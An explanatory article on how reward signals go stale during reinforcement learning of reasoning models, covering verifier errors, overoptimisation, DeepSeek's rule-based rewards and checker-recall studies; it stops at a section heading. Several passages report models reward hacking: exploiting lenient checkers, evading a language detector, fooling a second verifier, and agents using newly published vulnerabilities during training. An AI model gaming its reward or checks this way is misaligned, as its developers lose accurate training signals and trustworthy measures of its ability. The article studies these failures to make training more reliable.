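# Reward staleness in reinforcement learning for reasoning: rule-based checkers, process reward models and generative verifiers

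## What is a stale reward, and why does a long training run produce one?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe two main branches in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests.

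In both branches, developers usually build and test the scorer before the run starts, using text from an earlier model. Training then changes what the model writes. A reward is stale if it scored the earlier outputs accurately but this change has made it inaccurate on the current ones.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In each training step, the policy samples several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt. Each rollout is usually a chain of thought (written-out reasoning) followed by a final answer. A judge gives every rollout a reward, and an update to the policy's weights then makes the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy produces the next batch, and a run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

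Most open reasoning models use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. Its measure of how much better or worse a rollout did is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one problem, and the judge gives a reward of 1 to the two it accepts and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces all of an accepted response, including its reasoning.

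If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all of a group is right or nearly all of it is wrong. When all eight get the same reward, which is common, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the runs that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports, 57% of groups had eight right answers or eight wrong ones.

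The formula uses only rewards, so a wrong response that the judge accepts gets the same +1.73 as a right one. On a hard problem where no other response passes, the wrong response gets the full +2.65.

### The judges

Four kinds of judge are common in this field. A learned reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ways to train one: on right-or-wrong labels for whole responses, on numerical ratings, or on pairs of responses, where training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. A process reward model (PRM) is also learned, but it scores each step of a chain of thought, given the problem and the steps before it.

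A rule-based verifier is a hand-written program. It may extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key, run code against a test suite, or check a formal proof. A generative verifier is a language model that writes its reasoning about a response and then a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect", with or without a reference answer.

Any of these judges can accept an incorrect response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). To count these errors, researchers need an oracle reward, which is the reward a fully correct judge would give. They can compute it only on tasks where the truth is easy to establish.

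### Why the error rate moves while the judge stands still

A judge's false positive rate is an average over the policy's responses, so it depends on the policy as well as the judge. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) distinguishes this rate from the exploit rate, which is easy to confuse with it and also depends on the policy. The false positive rate is the number of wrongly accepted responses divided by the number of incorrect responses, while the exploit rate divides the same number by all responses sampled.

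Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) formalize this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. For a given prompt and a fixed verifier, the set of correct responses and the set of wrongly accepted ones stay the same throughout training, and only the policy's probability of sampling from each set changes.

As an invented example, a maths checker accepts any response that lists several candidate answers, as long as one of them is right. It grades all other responses correctly. At the start of training, the policy almost never writes such a list, but later in the run these lists make up 40% of outputs.

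| Share of the policy's outputs | Start of run | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Lists of candidates, wrongly accepted | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Incorrect and rejected | 69.9% | 25.0% |
| **Resulting figures** | | |
| Average training reward | 0.301 | 0.750 |
| False positive rate | 0.14% | 61.5% |
| Accepted responses that are wrong | 0.3% | 53.3% |
| Checker's overall accuracy | 99.9% | 60.0% |

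The checker has not changed, but the training reward has more than doubled while true accuracy has gained five points. Testing beforehand would probably have missed the flaw, because a random sample of 500 early responses has about a 61% chance of containing no lists. Lists grow from 0.1% to 40% of responses in fewer than nine doublings, which is not many for a behaviour that earns a positive advantage whenever it appears beside a rejected response.

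*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing happening in a controlled training experiment. The team trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker altered to accept wrong answers close enough to the true one. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of a 500-step run. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled. A checker's error rate can also fall during training. When the team made the checker reject every answer in English, the false negative rate began close to 1 and dropped quickly, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to evade the language detector.

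These errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the response or the prompt. Random errors, such as those from a checker that flips one verdict in five by chance, occur at a constant rate because the policy's behavior doesn't affect them.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the solution, even when no model is being trained. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through consistently, so the result looks sound. A judge should likewise miss a larger share of a policy's wrong solutions as the policy improves during training, though the experiment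 compared different models rather than following one through a run.

It is much less certain how often unaltered checkers drift like this. Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. For checkers that compare a response with a reference, they call the shift during training a hypothesis.

### Three ways of going stale

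A learned judge can meet text unlike its training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the standard RLHF arrangement, in which the reward model learns only from responses by the starting policy. Its parameters end up as the best available fit to human preferences on those responses. For a later policy, some other set of parameters would generally fit better, and the original set can at most tie with it, which typically happens only at the first update. More labels on the starting policy's responses do not help, since the argument holds even with unlimited data. The trouble is that the reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere, so the fit is good where the data lie, much as a straight line can follow one stretch of a curve and miss the rest. (The team's remedy is to retrain the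 reward model with the old labels reweighted towards what the current policy writes.)

The quantity that a judge learned to predict can also depend on the policy. This happens only with scores for unfinished work, and so only with PRMs. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of step label. A correctness label records whether the step is logically right, while a value label records how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer. Developers commonly estimate the value by having a model continue from that step many times and counting the successes. Suppose the early policy reaches the right answer in 2 of 16 continuations from a certain step, and the improved policy in 12 of 16. The step's value has risen from 0.125 to 0.75, although its text is the same. A PRM that still outputs 0.125 was exactly right about the old policy but is badly wrong about the new one, and unfamiliar text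 is not the cause of the error.

In the case in the table above, a fixed rule keeps making the same mistakes, but changes in the policy make them matter more. The training objective in RLVR is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrongly accepted one. Moya and colleagues note that this objective does not distinguish between the two. Under idealised gradient ascent, the total never falls, but the share from wrongly accepted responses may rise, fall or stay the same.

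| Judge | Text unlike its training data | Target that depends on the policy | Old mistakes, made more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model for whole responses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Process reward model | Yes | Yes, with value labels | Yes |
| Generative verifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule-based verifier | No | No | Yes |

Only the last column applies to rules. A hand-written program has no training data for the policy's outputs to drift away from, and whether a finished answer is correct does not depend on who wrote it. The last column applies to every judge because a frozen neural network is also a fixed function, so its mistakes on every text the policy could write are already determined. Rules and learned judges differ in where their mistakes come from and who can repair them. Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs can correct a learned judge, while somebody has to notice the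 fault in a rule and rewrite it.

A "yes" in the table means that a reward could become stale, but it may not. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a judge that its developers calibrated once, on answers from four other models, and then froze. During 100 steps of training on a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, the judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no upward trend. This is a solid counterexample because it was measured on all 25,600 samples of the run, although 100 steps is short.

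### Overoptimisation against a frozen reward model

The classic measurement of decay predates reasoning models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true performance changes when a policy trains for a long time against a frozen learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised the policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

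The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the curve

R = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller β, hence a later and gentler decline. Without a penalty on drift, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew about in proportion to the length of the run. That is the plainest reason why long runs are the ones at risk.

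Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to samples leaving the reward model's training distribution. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly. For the gold score to fall, there must be another problem, such as a proxy that learned "longer is better" from data in which this was true and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They also calculated that retraining the proxy k times during the run would add β d log k to the final gold score. This rests on assumptions they did not test, including that α and β stay the same from round to round.

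Later work ties the safe distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. Their experiments selected among or reweighted sampled responses and did not run reinforcement learning. If the result carries over, labelling more data in advance is an expensive way to prepare for a long run. Rule-based rewards seemed to avoid this problem, and DeepSeek chose them for its R1 reasoning model partly for their resistance to hacking.

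### Stale rollouts are a different problem

Engineers also use "staleness" for a lag in the training data. In asynchronous training, some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights, so a batch may come from a policy that is several updates old. *Probe the Harness* (2026) recreates this lag deliberately by copying new weights to the sampler only once every N updates or by training on batches from k updates earlier. The harm from this lag varies. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, reports similar reward gains per step with staleness settings of 16 and 32, but slower convergence in a smaller model with few samples.

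The usual correction is an importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how GRPO multiplies each advantage by this ratio, so that old rollouts count roughly as if the current policy had generated them. Because the ratio is always positive, it can enlarge or shrink the advantage of a wrongly accepted response but cannot turn a reward into a penalty.

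A stale reward is a wrong score, even though the text it scores can be seconds old, whereas a stale rollout is old text whose score may still be right. *DeepSeekMath* made a single policy update after each round of sampling in its standard set-up, so its rollouts were not stale. It still warns that as training progresses "the old reward model may not be sufficient", and it tests a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest samples.

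## Which parts of reasoning training have moved to rule-based rewards?

*DeepSeekMath* tested repeated retraining of the reward model as a remedy for staleness. By the end of 2024, two developers had instead removed the learned reward model from some of their tasks. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the usual RLHF objective, including the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a checking function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 for anything else.

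RLVR at first covered a narrow range of tasks. It was the last stage of Tülu 3's training, after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example responses) and preference tuning, and it used 29,946 prompts. About a quarter were school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, another quarter were harder problems from MATH, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. The team left coding tasks for later work. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the stage raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the average score across the evaluation suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

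The team also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the checker's, but this made the results noisier, and they advise against it. They still used the learned model to initialize the weights of the value model, a network that estimates the expected reward during training.

Verifiable rewards did not prevent overoptimisation. When a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, the average score across all evaluations usually fell. This could happen even if the checker remained accurate, because the policy may have improved at the maths problems it was graded on while getting worse at skills that were not checked.

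DeepSeek made a similar change in V3, its general-purpose model released in December 2024. It used rule-based rewards for maths problems with a definite answer and for programming problems with test cases. A learned reward model compared free-form answers with a reference and scored creative writing, which has no reference.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained from V3's pretrained base model by reinforcement learning alone, using only rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the correct one or the code passed tests. A format reward of equal weight depended on whether the reasoning was between the required tags. During the 10,400-step run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

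The policy drifted a long way in that time. Words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared in early reflections, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty limited drift between replacements but not over the whole run.

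Judging by Gao and colleagues' experiments, this would be risky with a frozen reward model. An answer matcher ignores the reasoning, so new habits of reasoning cannot cause scoring errors, but a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Some of DeepSeek's training data consisted of multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

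R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in more stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought. The first stage of reinforcement learning then used rule-based rewards again and added one for the reasoning itself, based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score.

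Next, DeepSeek sampled responses from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones for another round of fine-tuning. This round also included questions that rules could not grade. For some of these, V3 served as a generative verifier, comparing the model's answer with a reference. V3's mistakes could enter the training data, but the policy could not adapt to them step by step because DeepSeek was filtering the outputs of a single fixed checkpoint.

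Learned rewards entered the reinforcement learning only in its second and last stage. Rules still graded maths, code and logic. For general requests DeepSeek used two reward models:

- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had compared. It read only the final summary, so as to interfere less with the reasoning.
- The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It read the whole response, chain of thought included.

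DeepSeek trained both models on texts of at most 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when the models scored the policy's responses. The first reinforcement learning stage had allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and the second kept most of the same settings. The safety model may therefore have had to score texts several times longer than any it was trained on.

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the final 400. Rules covered a little over half of the prompts, with about 80,000 reasoning prompts and 66,000 general ones.

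Those 400 steps probably mattered a good deal. Over the last stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its maths and code scores improved only slightly. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its grader, so some of the gain may come from changes that model judges rate more highly than people would.

### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of the reasoning stages

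*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for using rule-based rewards instead of neural reward models in reasoning training. Neural reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. The second reason bears directly on staleness, since DeepSeek preferred a reward it would not have to retrain.

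The developers also tried a process reward model (PRM), which they list among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Deciding whether a given step was correct was also hard, because automatic labelling might not be good enough and manual labelling does not scale. They add that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so resources would again be needed for retraining. They still consider PRMs good at reranking finished responses and guiding a search.

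This evidence is weaker than its influence might suggest. The passage gives no measurements, and for its claim about hacking it cites Gao and colleagues, who studied reward models that score whole responses. The developers also say that their failure does not show that PRMs cannot work.

DeepSeek documents reward hacking in more detail for the helpfulness model. As training against this model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes such behaviour to systematic biases in the reward model. It says that more steps with the preference-based reward may lead to hacking, so it used this reward only in the last 400 steps.

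The result is limited evidence of staleness. A coding score does not measure helpfulness, so the curve cannot show whether the reward model's judgments of helpfulness became less accurate. It also cannot distinguish between a bias present from the start and errors on unfamiliar text. It does show that a bad reward for general requests can harm coding, because all tasks share one set of weights. This can happen even though tests can grade code well.

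### Rewards by domain in 2025 and 2026

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, it has dropped reward models that output a single number. It now writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, and a generative verifier uses them to judge responses. The policy itself acts as the verifier, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust.

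DeepSeek also changed the last stage of training. It trains separate specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, each with its own rewards, then distils more than ten of them into one final model. The final model writes responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This step uses no checker, and the final model has no reward to inflate, though it can inherit whatever a specialist learned from a faulty reward.

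*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps this recipe and puts most of the effort into building tasks, including long coding tasks graded by tests. The table combines these accounts with the earlier ones.

| Task | Judge in reinforcement learning | Described in |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with a short final answer | Answer matching | Lambert and colleagues; *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Mathematical proofs | None (DeepSeek left them out as too hard to grade) | *DeepSeek-R1* |
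| Contest programming and bug fixing | Test suites | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Long tasks for coding agents | Tests that other agents write and inspect | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Science questions and logic puzzles | Matching of the chosen option or number | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | A program for each type of constraint | Lambert and colleagues |
| Language and length of the response | Share of words in the target language; length penalty | *DeepSeek-R1*; *DeepSeek-V4* |
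| Open-ended requests | Learned reward model (2025); rubrics with a generative verifier (2026) | *DeepSeek-R1*; *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Harmlessness | Learned reward model | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The row on proofs shows how the choice of reward shapes the choice of problems. DeepSeek did not find a rule for every kind of mathematics, so it trained on the kinds that had one.

Rubrics are also used outside DeepSeek. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rules for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training with rubrics depends strongly on the quality of the verifier that applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based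 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it. Training these models therefore still involves learned judges for open-ended work, and those judges can still go stale.

The table covers two developers, and others may use rule-based rewards for different parts of training. Closed developers' practices are the hardest to determine. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that post-training data had not been released for any of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Outside work on closed models does not show which rewards their developers used. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), for example, rewards OpenAI's model for code that runs correctly, but this is further training on top of whatever rewards OpenAI had used. Any figure for the share of frontier training that uses rule-based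 rewards would be a guess.

### The claim that rules resist manipulation

The argument for rule-based rewards comes mainly from DeepSeek. When it described V3's training, it recommended rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation and are therefore more reliable. *DeepSeek-R1* repeats this argument and extends it to language models that compare an answer with a known correct one, calling both methods "robust mechanisms" against reward hacking. The developers limit the claim about language models to short, well-defined answers. If a model assigns rewards without a known correct answer, they expect exploitation to get easier as training progresses.

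This wording supports the claim that rules are harder to hack than learned models, but DeepSeek does not say that rules cannot be hacked.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for the modest claim. A policy that spent 10,400 steps mainly learning to exploit its checker would not have gained 62 points on a competition outside its training set. R1 also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training. But these scores are indirect evidence, because they don't measure how many wrong responses the checker accepted during training. DeepSeek also did not report a controlled comparison. It documented hacking in training for helpfulness, while the long run without apparent hacking was on reasoning tasks, so the difference could be due to the type of judge, the type of task, or both.

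*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* says that deterministic rewards remove the ambiguity and bias of human preferences, but that models can still exploit loopholes in the verification to collect the reward without solving the task.

Rule-based rewards often depend on generated material, such as test cases. The original tests for 7,655 contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, V2.5, write programs that produce test inputs. DeepSeek used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. These tests distinguish correct from incorrect programs among those already collected, but a later policy may write programs with different faults, which the tests are not guaranteed to catch.

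By September 2026, DeepSeek was maintaining its tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a pipeline in which several agents attempt each new coding task. Another agent reads their attempts and looks for errors, mismatches between the tests and the task description, and "hackability risks", and a repair agent fixes the faults. Whenever a task goes into a new training run, the pipeline audits it again using the new policy's attempts. DeepSeek had adopted rules partly to avoid retraining its reward models, but it now does much of that maintenance on the tasks instead.

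The audits have not stopped reward hacking. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that DeepSeek's technical report describes it happening during training, with agents occasionally using newly published vulnerabilities. An inspector that approved a task before a vulnerability was published could hardly have screened for it.

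## Does a fixed answer checker become less accurate as the model improves?

A policy can hack a rule-based checker only if the checker accepts some wrong responses. Rule-based maths checkers seldom do, but they often reject correct answers. The rejection rate depends on how the policy writes its answers and which problems it can solve, so a fixed checker's accuracy can rise or fall during training.

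### How a checker rejects a right answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. An error at any of these steps can lead the checker to reject a correct answer.

Developers commonly tell the policy to put its final answer in a box, using the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker ignores everything outside the box. A response that gives the right answer in its last sentence but leaves out the box receives no reward. This strictness can reduce the number of wrong responses the checker accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a maths checker that took the first number it found as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker cut that number to 28.

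Normalisation removes things that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces and units, but only those the programmer thought of. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, rejected the fraction 1/2 when a full stop followed it. The checker in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) did not remove degree signs, so it marked 62° wrong against a reference answer of 62.

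The simplest test of equivalence compares two answers as strings, so it treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 to a probability problem because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, which is exactly equal. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the paper's rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives.

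More elaborate checkers compare numerical values or use computer algebra, but they can still lack the context needed to match equivalent answers. For example, a checker can match 45° with π/4 only if it has the information that the question asks for an angle. Checkers may also fail to match answers that differ in notation or wording, such as "k < −5" and the interval (−∞, −5), or "odd" and "any odd number of participants".

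Looser rules can accept wrong answers. One checker that Xin tested allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

### Recall on different problems and different models

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these failures occur on real model outputs. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets and collected two responses per problem, which gave 8,000 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

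The team tested three rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open model that writes long chains of thought. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 0.99 on all four sets. The table gives recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. The last column comes from a separate test on general science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
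|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The often-quoted average of 86% is for VERL, which mainly compares strings. The other two checkers interpret LaTeX and miss about half as many correct answers in mathematics as VERL does. All three do badly on science questions, where the answers take more varied forms.

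Recall also depended on which model wrote the answers. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on two long-reasoning models and was higher on weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers the rules often misjudge.

Even a reward with no learned component can go stale if, as the policy improves, more of its right answers take forms that the checker often rejects. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of right answers that are plain numbers and 60% of those that are complicated expressions. Early in training, plain numbers make up 95% of the policy's right answers, so the checker's recall is 0.96. Later, the policy solves more of the hard problems, plain numbers fall to 75% of its right answers, and recall drops to 0.89.

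Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish that a fixed checker becomes less accurate during training, because it covers different models rather than checkpoints of one run. The models differ in how they format answers as well as in ability. In the same work, the team tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify as the judge. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems and compared the checker's reward with an oracle reward from GPT-4o. The two rewards stayed close throughout. This was one run with a fairly small model, on a dataset with many plain numerical answers, so it doesn't show whether the same holds on harder material.

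### Why one checker has many error rates

Xin's audit tests checkers without any policy. It rewrites reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so every rejection must be an error. Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, scoring each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

Math-Verify accepted 53.8% of the equivalent rewrites when set to read plain expressions and 79.9% in its default LaTeX setting. A checker that tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%, and it crashed or returned no verdict on the rest. A string normaliser based on the one in *DeepSeekMath* accepted 95.2%. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rare forms, acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

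A string-based checker did best here, although string matching did worst on Huang and colleagues' real responses. The programs are not identical, but the mix of answers probably explains much of the difference. At least half of the rewrites given to each checker changed only spacing or punctuation, which a string normaliser handles well. These changes also caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, so a few lines of code could fix most of those failures. Xin points out that real policies do not produce the rewrites in these proportions, and the audit included no training runs, so its acceptance rates do not predict the error rate in a run.

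Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, used real responses instead. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and the team counted a response as right only if both models judged it right. By this standard, 38.5% of the rejected responses were right. The team manually checked 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one.

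The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. Some of the listed examples are approximations, such as 85.71 for 600/7, which a strict examiner might also reject.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that are correct, which is different from the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that are rejected. It would rise as the policy improved even if the checker's recall stayed the same. With recall fixed at 0.90, 9% of rejected responses are correct when the policy is right half the time, and 47% are correct when it is right 90% of the time. Late in a successful run, a large share of the responses that training makes less likely may therefore be correct.

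### What the rejections cost

When the checker rejects a correct response and accepts another to the same problem, the update makes sound reasoning less likely. When it rejects every response sampled for a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem, even if some of the responses were correct.

This second outcome matters most on problems whose answers are hard to check. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested three rule-based checkers on 250 such problems selected by Xu and colleagues. Recall was 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4%, while precision was at least 96%. With recall of 10.1%, eight correct responses would all fail the check 43% of the time if the failures were independent, but they are not, because responses to one problem tend to share a form. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight, though shared difficulty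 may explain part of it. Tao and colleagues argue that training then concentrates on problems that are easy to check.

Xu and colleagues measured how often Prime Verifier rejected right answers during GRPO runs on 5,000 hard problems. They had language models re-grade every rollout, and on average about 20% of rollouts were right answers that the checker had rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no right answer for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. These figures may be too high, because the team chose problems that other models seldom solved, and a problem looks hard if the checker can't recognise its right answer.

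The share of problems with at least one wrongly rejected rollout reached 46.7% in one run and 50.5% in the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy was exploring more varied formats. But this share is cumulative, so it could only rise, and its rise doesn't show whether the checker was getting worse. Later in training, the checker and the re-grading differed less in how many problems gave a useful learning signal.

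Repairing the false negatives brings moderate gains. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejects. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the benchmark of hard-to-check problems, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The team graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself, which rejects some correct answers because of their form, so those scores may understate the benefit.

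Huang and colleagues also added a small language model as a second checker, this time after Math-Verify. This raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter. On general science, where Math-Verify's recall was only 0.47, a different second checker added 3.6 points. However, the policy learned to fool a second checker that the team had fine-tuned for the task.

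The harm from these errors depends heavily on the training data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that models trained on DeepScaleR with various rule-based and model-based verifiers ended within two points of each other, and that the choice of verifier mattered much more when answers were harder to check. Training only on problems with simple answers avoids most false negatives, but Xu and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored 53.0% on the hard-to-check problems, while one trained on harder-to-check material with the same imperfect checker scored 58.6%.

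### How policies adapt to the checker

Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but the checker rejects six because they have a full stop after the boxed answer. The policy learns no mathematics from this group, but it becomes less likely to write the full stop, so the checker's false negative rate falls.

Egashira and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They made a checker reject correct answers containing the LaTeX code that opens a displayed equation, which their policies often used under normal training. The policy first stopped using the code and then learned arithmetic as usual. This delayed learning, but the policy ended with about the same true accuracy as in a run with a correct checker.

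The policy can adapt to the checker only if it sometimes writes an accepted form and the same habit works on many problems. It can learn to drop a full stop, for example, because that always helps, but it cannot learn a general rule for whether the next answer key will use an interval or an inequality. Formatting errors should therefore shrink during a run, while errors tied to particular reference answers should persist and perhaps become more common as the policy solves harder problems. The narrowing gap in Xu and colleagues' runs is consistent with a fall in formatting errors, but nobody appears to have separated the two kinds of error across the checkpoints of a long run.

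Adaptation also makes progress harder to measure. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, the checker with the degree-sign fault supplied the reward for some runs and scored the evaluations. Correcting the fault changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts, all from "wrong" to "right". But a policy may change its answer format during training, so a fault like this can affect the original and trained models differently. For example, a policy that stopped writing degree signs would seem to have improved at geometry even if nothing else had changed.

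### Proof checkers certify only the formal statement

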